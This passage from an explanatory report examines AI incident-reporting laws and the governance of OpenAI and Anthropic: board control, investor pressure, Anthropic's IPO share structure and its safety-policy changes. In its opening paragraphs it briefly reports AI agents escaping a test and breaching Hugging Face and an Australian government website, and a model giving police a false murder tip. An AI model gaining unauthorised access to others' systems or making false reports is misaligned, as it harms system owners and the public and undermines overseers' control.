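The deadlines themselves are reasonable. If they had applied to every incident, and to notices sent to the victims, Anthropic's warning of 27 July would have met even New York's 72-hour limit. Its call to the Philadelphia police, nine days after it found the tip, would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's. OpenAI's email to Australia would have missed both by a wide margin, since 15 days from 12 August ended on 27 August.

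Legislators had a reason to set the threshold high, since an emergency office that received notices about every odd web request in billions of test runs would soon stop reading them. But the law could easily define a middle category, in which a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. The company would have to tell the owner promptly and the state soon after. This rule would cover the Australian and Hugging Face breaches, but still not the Philadelphia tip. The Australian government is now reviewing what AI companies should have to report, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, and Information Age says the affair has strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. Constantin notes that European rules might not cover a model used only inside the company.

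SB 53 would have helped the people who signed OpenAI's exit contracts only a little. A safety researcher could now report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general whatever the contract said. The law does not protect employees who speak to a newspaper, or those whose jobs do not involve managing these risks. Devin Kim, the former xAI engineer, is relying on California's older and broader law for employees who report violations. California has adopted part of the letter's first two requests and neither of the other two.

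Audits could catch what incident reports miss, because an auditor can ask to see how the company responded to its own alarms. An auditor who compared OpenAI's safety rules with its records from late May would have found that a test continued after the models had got out. That finding might come a year later, too late to help Hugging Face, but staff who expect an audit have more reason to stop a test at the time. Much will depend on who picks and pays the auditors, since a firm hoping for next year's contract is in a position rather like that of Chan's testers.

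None of the three laws specifies which precautions a company must take in a test. In September 2026 a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and asked the court to order such precautions. An OpenAI spokesperson called the breach serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI may be able to argue that the group has no right to sue, because the agents entered another company's systems. If the case goes ahead, the group could demand internal records from May and June, and the public might learn why nobody stopped the test.

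## Investors and control at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under all three state laws, the company that built a model still decides whether to release it. Whether a safety warning stops a release therefore depends on who inside the company can insist on heeding it, and on what the people who would lose money can do in response. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose unusual legal forms to keep investors from having the final say. OpenAI's structure failed within five days of its directors relying on it, and Anthropic's has not yet been tested in this way.

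### OpenAI's capped profits

Altman, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, so it had no shares to sell. By 2019 it needed more computing power than donors would pay for, so it set up a company that could take investors' money. The non-profit's directors controlled the company, and most of them owned no part of it. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and the non-profit would receive anything above the cap. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

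The cap probably did little to make investors cautious. Someone who put in $10 million could still collect $1 billion, a bigger multiple than the one success returned in the earlier example, where it tripled the whole fund. The voting rules looked like a much stronger safeguard. Investors had no say in choosing directors, and the directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity.

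### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave no example. The board had the power to stop ChatGPT's release, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the following year that it had learned of the launch from Twitter.

In Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, who was also a director, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that year, Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for GPT-4 Turbo to go before the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. When she checked, the company's top lawyer was confused about where Altman had got that impression.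 It may have been a misunderstanding.

The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review Sam Altman's dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. But a loss of trust also affects safety, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model has been through its tests.

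Investors including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. They couldn't outvote the board, but OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, and Semafor reported that Microsoft had so far paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised. Microsoft also offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026). They had a financial reason as well as a personal one, because Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Altman was back by the fifth day, and Toner, Sutskever and another director lost their seats.

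It is hard to say how much of this the investors caused. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the directors would not explain themselves, which lost the directors the support they most needed. But Microsoft's offer turned the staff's anger into a credible threat, because formal control of a company is worth very little if all its engineers can leave for a richer employer.

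Fortune compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker with an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. Fried, a critic of that arrangement, told the magazine that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted". OpenAI's directors had similar rights but could do very little in practice.

### Funding that depended on a new legal form

Unlike in the cases of Uber, Character.AI and xAI, there is a record of investors telling OpenAI what to do. In October 2024, OpenAI closed the funding round during which it had released o1, raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its legal form within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if the change had not happened by the end of the year. These conditions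 concerned the investors' rights to profits, not release dates, but they show that investors without votes can get a company to change its legal form.

OpenAI first planned to take control away from the non-profit. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, and adopted a compromise in October. The operating company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, and the caps on investors' returns were removed. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with staff and other investors holding the rest.

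The OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the mission. On paper, these rules are a stronger safeguard than the one that failed in 2023, because they specify the decision and who can make it.

The Foundation's control over releases has two weaknesses. When the new structure took effect, almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the operating company's board, so directors who overruled the company would mostly be overruling themselves. The Foundation also owned shares worth about $130 billion, and halting a release could reduce their value. OpenAI's staff, not the committee, publicly explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, so the case provides little evidence of whether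 the committee would ever overrule Altman.

Musk, who had given the non-profit tens of millions of dollars, claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors. Musk owns a competitor and so had an obvious interest in restricting OpenAI, but the case produced sworn evidence about the 2023 dispute that OpenAI would probably not have published voluntarily.

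### Why Altman put off a listing

In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would delay the listing it had filed for in June, because going public could pressure the company to put investors' expectations first. At about the same time, OpenAI was in talks to raise at least $30 billion privately.

It is reasonable to worry that a stock market listing will make a company less willing to delay a model for safety reasons. A listed company reports its sales every three months and its share price can fall the same day, as both its managers and the staff who own shares know. But private investors have expectations too, and OpenAI was raising them. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic listed, at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. According to one of them, OpenAI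 told investors that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that annualised revenue would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year. That is a 40% increase in a few months, and a forecast like that becomes a target once investors have bought shares because of it.

Only private investors are known to have changed how OpenAI works. Altman's other reasons for staying private may matter more. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that he called going public this year "ill-advised" and that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Staying private also lets OpenAI avoid publishing a prospectus, and Anthropic's contained much that outsiders had been asking about for years.

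### Who votes at Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after becoming disillusioned with Altman's leadership. It is also a public benefit corporation. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion, the most in any listing so far. The shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. They closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised to staff.

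Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains who holds them.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | No |
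| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own charitable fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Buyers of class A shares can't outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their votes, those votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' voting share ends after fewer than three founders remain, following a delay that Lichtenberg gives as 90 days and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives as about three years.

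The Trust is meant to protect the mission. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they elect and remove most of the directors. Four of the five seats are filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank; former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the trustees would govern a company well but doubts that they amount to an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Neither man is an AI researcher, although the head of a drug company has years of experience deciding whether products are safe enough to sell.

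The Trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to dismiss him. One of the Trust's board seats needs further approval, so its majority may depend on someone else's consent. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust.

When the terms were still secret, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust. Under the new rules, outside investors can't do this, but the people who run and staff the company can. This closely resembles what happened at OpenAI, where employees defeated a board that had every legal right to act. Anthropic's employees now have a formal role in overruling the Trust. Mowshowitz says their class E votes depend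 almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which favours people who at least say they want something besides money. Those pledges are still worth more when the share price is high.

Outside shareholders who think Anthropic is ignoring its own trust agreement can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must keep those shares throughout the case, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). A tenth of all Anthropic's shares was worth about $130 billion at the end of the first day of trading. The threshold is lower because class N shares don't vote, but no ordinary investor will reach it.

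Delaware law does let holders of about $2 million of a listed company's shares sue over the directors' separate duty to balance profit against the public purpose. People injured by the company's products cannot sue over that duty, though the law requires directors to consider their interests.

SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, has no such trust. It raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Los Angeles Times puts the sum at about $86 billion, which probably includes extra shares that the banks sold. Musk owned about half the company shortly before the listing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so he needs little support from other shareholders. Public shareholders at both companies have given up the power to force or prevent a release. That protects safety only as far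 as the people in control care about it, and Grok's weak safeguards seem to have come largely from Musk.

### Money that doesn't need a vote

Anthropic has little reason to fear running out of cash, the simplest cause of a hasty launch. Its Wall Street listing and the $26 billion that suppliers invested alongside it left the company with about $230 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Anthropic has suggested that it won't need to sell more shares for the foreseeable future.

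Sharma proposes that a board should estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, $5.4 billion more than in the second. If a delay wiped out growth of that size, the loss would be a little over 2% of the company's cash. The share price is more exposed, since a 1% fall would cost shareholders about $13 billion. The founders would bear around $1.5 billion of that, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

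The contracts for computing power are a greater constraint. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from an amended filing that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Anthropic has to pay for much of it whether or not it uses the machines. The sum is less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic plans to spread the spending until 2045 and its sales are growing fast. But a company with such large fixed costs has to keep selling, and the founders can't use their 50.1% of the votes to cancel its leases.

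Anthropic's lenders and suppliers also have their own interests in the company. Google and Amazon are among its largest shareholders, and they also supply it and resell its products. Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in the private sale. Anthropic has committed $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business, which competes with it. Any of these companies could put pressure on Anthropic without having a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. No evidence has emerged that any of them has asked Anthropic to rush a model, and because Anthropic relies on several suppliers, it is less exposed to any one of them than OpenAI was to Microsoft.

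### What Anthropic told its investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. In SpaceX's, they took up 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some of Anthropic's warnings come close to the accusation that developers release systems before they understand them. The company tells investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's acknowledgement that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

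This admission is less revealing than it seems, because lawyers put every danger they can think of into a prospectus. Shareholders can sue over a risk the company left out, but rarely over one it described. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays the danger down. In his reading, Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, treats controlling its models as a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much it would pay for safety.

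The passage on insurance is more revealing because it describes a fact about the market. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's view that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Trout's $20 billion threshold rested on much the same limit on what insurers can cover. Anthropic could now pay a claim of that size from cash, but limited liability would still protect its shareholders from the part of any claim above about $1 trillion.

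Anthropic also told investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if its share price fell as a result. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this duty. There was little sign of such a discount in November, when about half of the institutions that asked for shares got none. Estimates of the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in the preceding weeks, but The Paypers links the fall to a briefing on Anthropic's finances and a drop in technology shares.

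### Investors who think the danger exaggerated

Some buyers presumably don't believe the warnings, and several well-known investors have said they don't. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, wrote after the 2023 dismissal that the directors' misplaced faith in effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear AI, could have held back AI's benefits. Marc Andreessen, whose firm also invested in OpenAI, has described fear of AI as a moral panic. David Sacks, a venture investor who was then advising the White House, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. Jensen Huang said earlier that year that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Nvidia, which Huang ran until November 2026, has since invested in Anthropic.

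Anthropic's critics have a point about its motives. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and strict rules are easier for a trillion-dollar company to follow than for a new one. But Sacks's complaint is about what Anthropic gains from its warnings, and the warnings can benefit Anthropic and still be correct. The investors have interests of their own, since anyone who owns part of an AI company and thinks the danger is imaginary will see every delay as a pure loss.

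Other investors take model misbehaviour seriously because it hurts sales. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* that the more immediate question was whether Anthropic could grow if its models misbehaved. Shareholders who think like this would support a delay to fix an unreliable agent, but probably not a delay that protected only outsiders.

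Critics on the other side think Anthropic has already given in to commercial pressure. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, includes the claim that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its safety rules do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that on the day of the listing, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September, joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI.

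### The promise to pause

The critics' best evidence is the change to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a promise, according to TIME, to delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, in the newsletter itbb, reports that Anthropic also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

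Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if a cautious developer stops, the least cautious ones will set the pace. The research institute GovAI largely accepted this, and thought an honest limit was better than a promise nobody would keep. It found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and observed that many companies had copied the original framework.

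Under the new condition, Anthropic would behave like the clear leader in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But actual leads are small. In late 2026, the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of each other on Artificial Analysis's index. If all three companies adopted Anthropic's rule, each could sincerely believe that another was ahead, and none of them would have to stop.

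Sharma says that under the current policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' systems make the danger unavoidable anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve. This puts an outside check where it is most useful, on the excuse that a rival would release the same thing. Sharma asks who would make sure that the approvals came before the release, and how the company would settle a disagreement between the board, the Trust and the managers.

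Anthropic says little in its prospectus to suggest that it would slow down by itself. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but expects any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to speed up its own research. The reason is partly commercial, as Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The newspaper also quotes Anthropic's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic adds in the November amendment that it may "imminently" reach the point its policy defines as a dramatic acceleration of progress by AI.

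### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The prospectus had given investors little reason to expect a delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

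The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the big run may start with better methods, and because the delay doesn't slow OpenAI, Google or the Chinese developers. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and the group has had to revise its forecasts before, but even if the estimate is five times too low, the postponement would be only a couple of weeks.

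If Anthropic uses the six-week delay to make its weights harder to steal, or to find out why a model exceeds its instructions, its next model will be safer whenever it is released. Announcing the delay also gives rivals an example and makes it a little harder for them to say that nobody else would wait.

The delay cost Anthropic little, because it had just raised $107 billion and its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, was already ahead of its rivals' on that index. Amodei chose the delay himself, so he can also end it. The pause on releases could cost far more if it lasts, because Fable 5.2 will be six months old in May and Anthropic earns most of its money from models younger than that. Unless the company publishes the standard its filters have to meet, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it resumes releases because the filters have improved or because sales have slowed.
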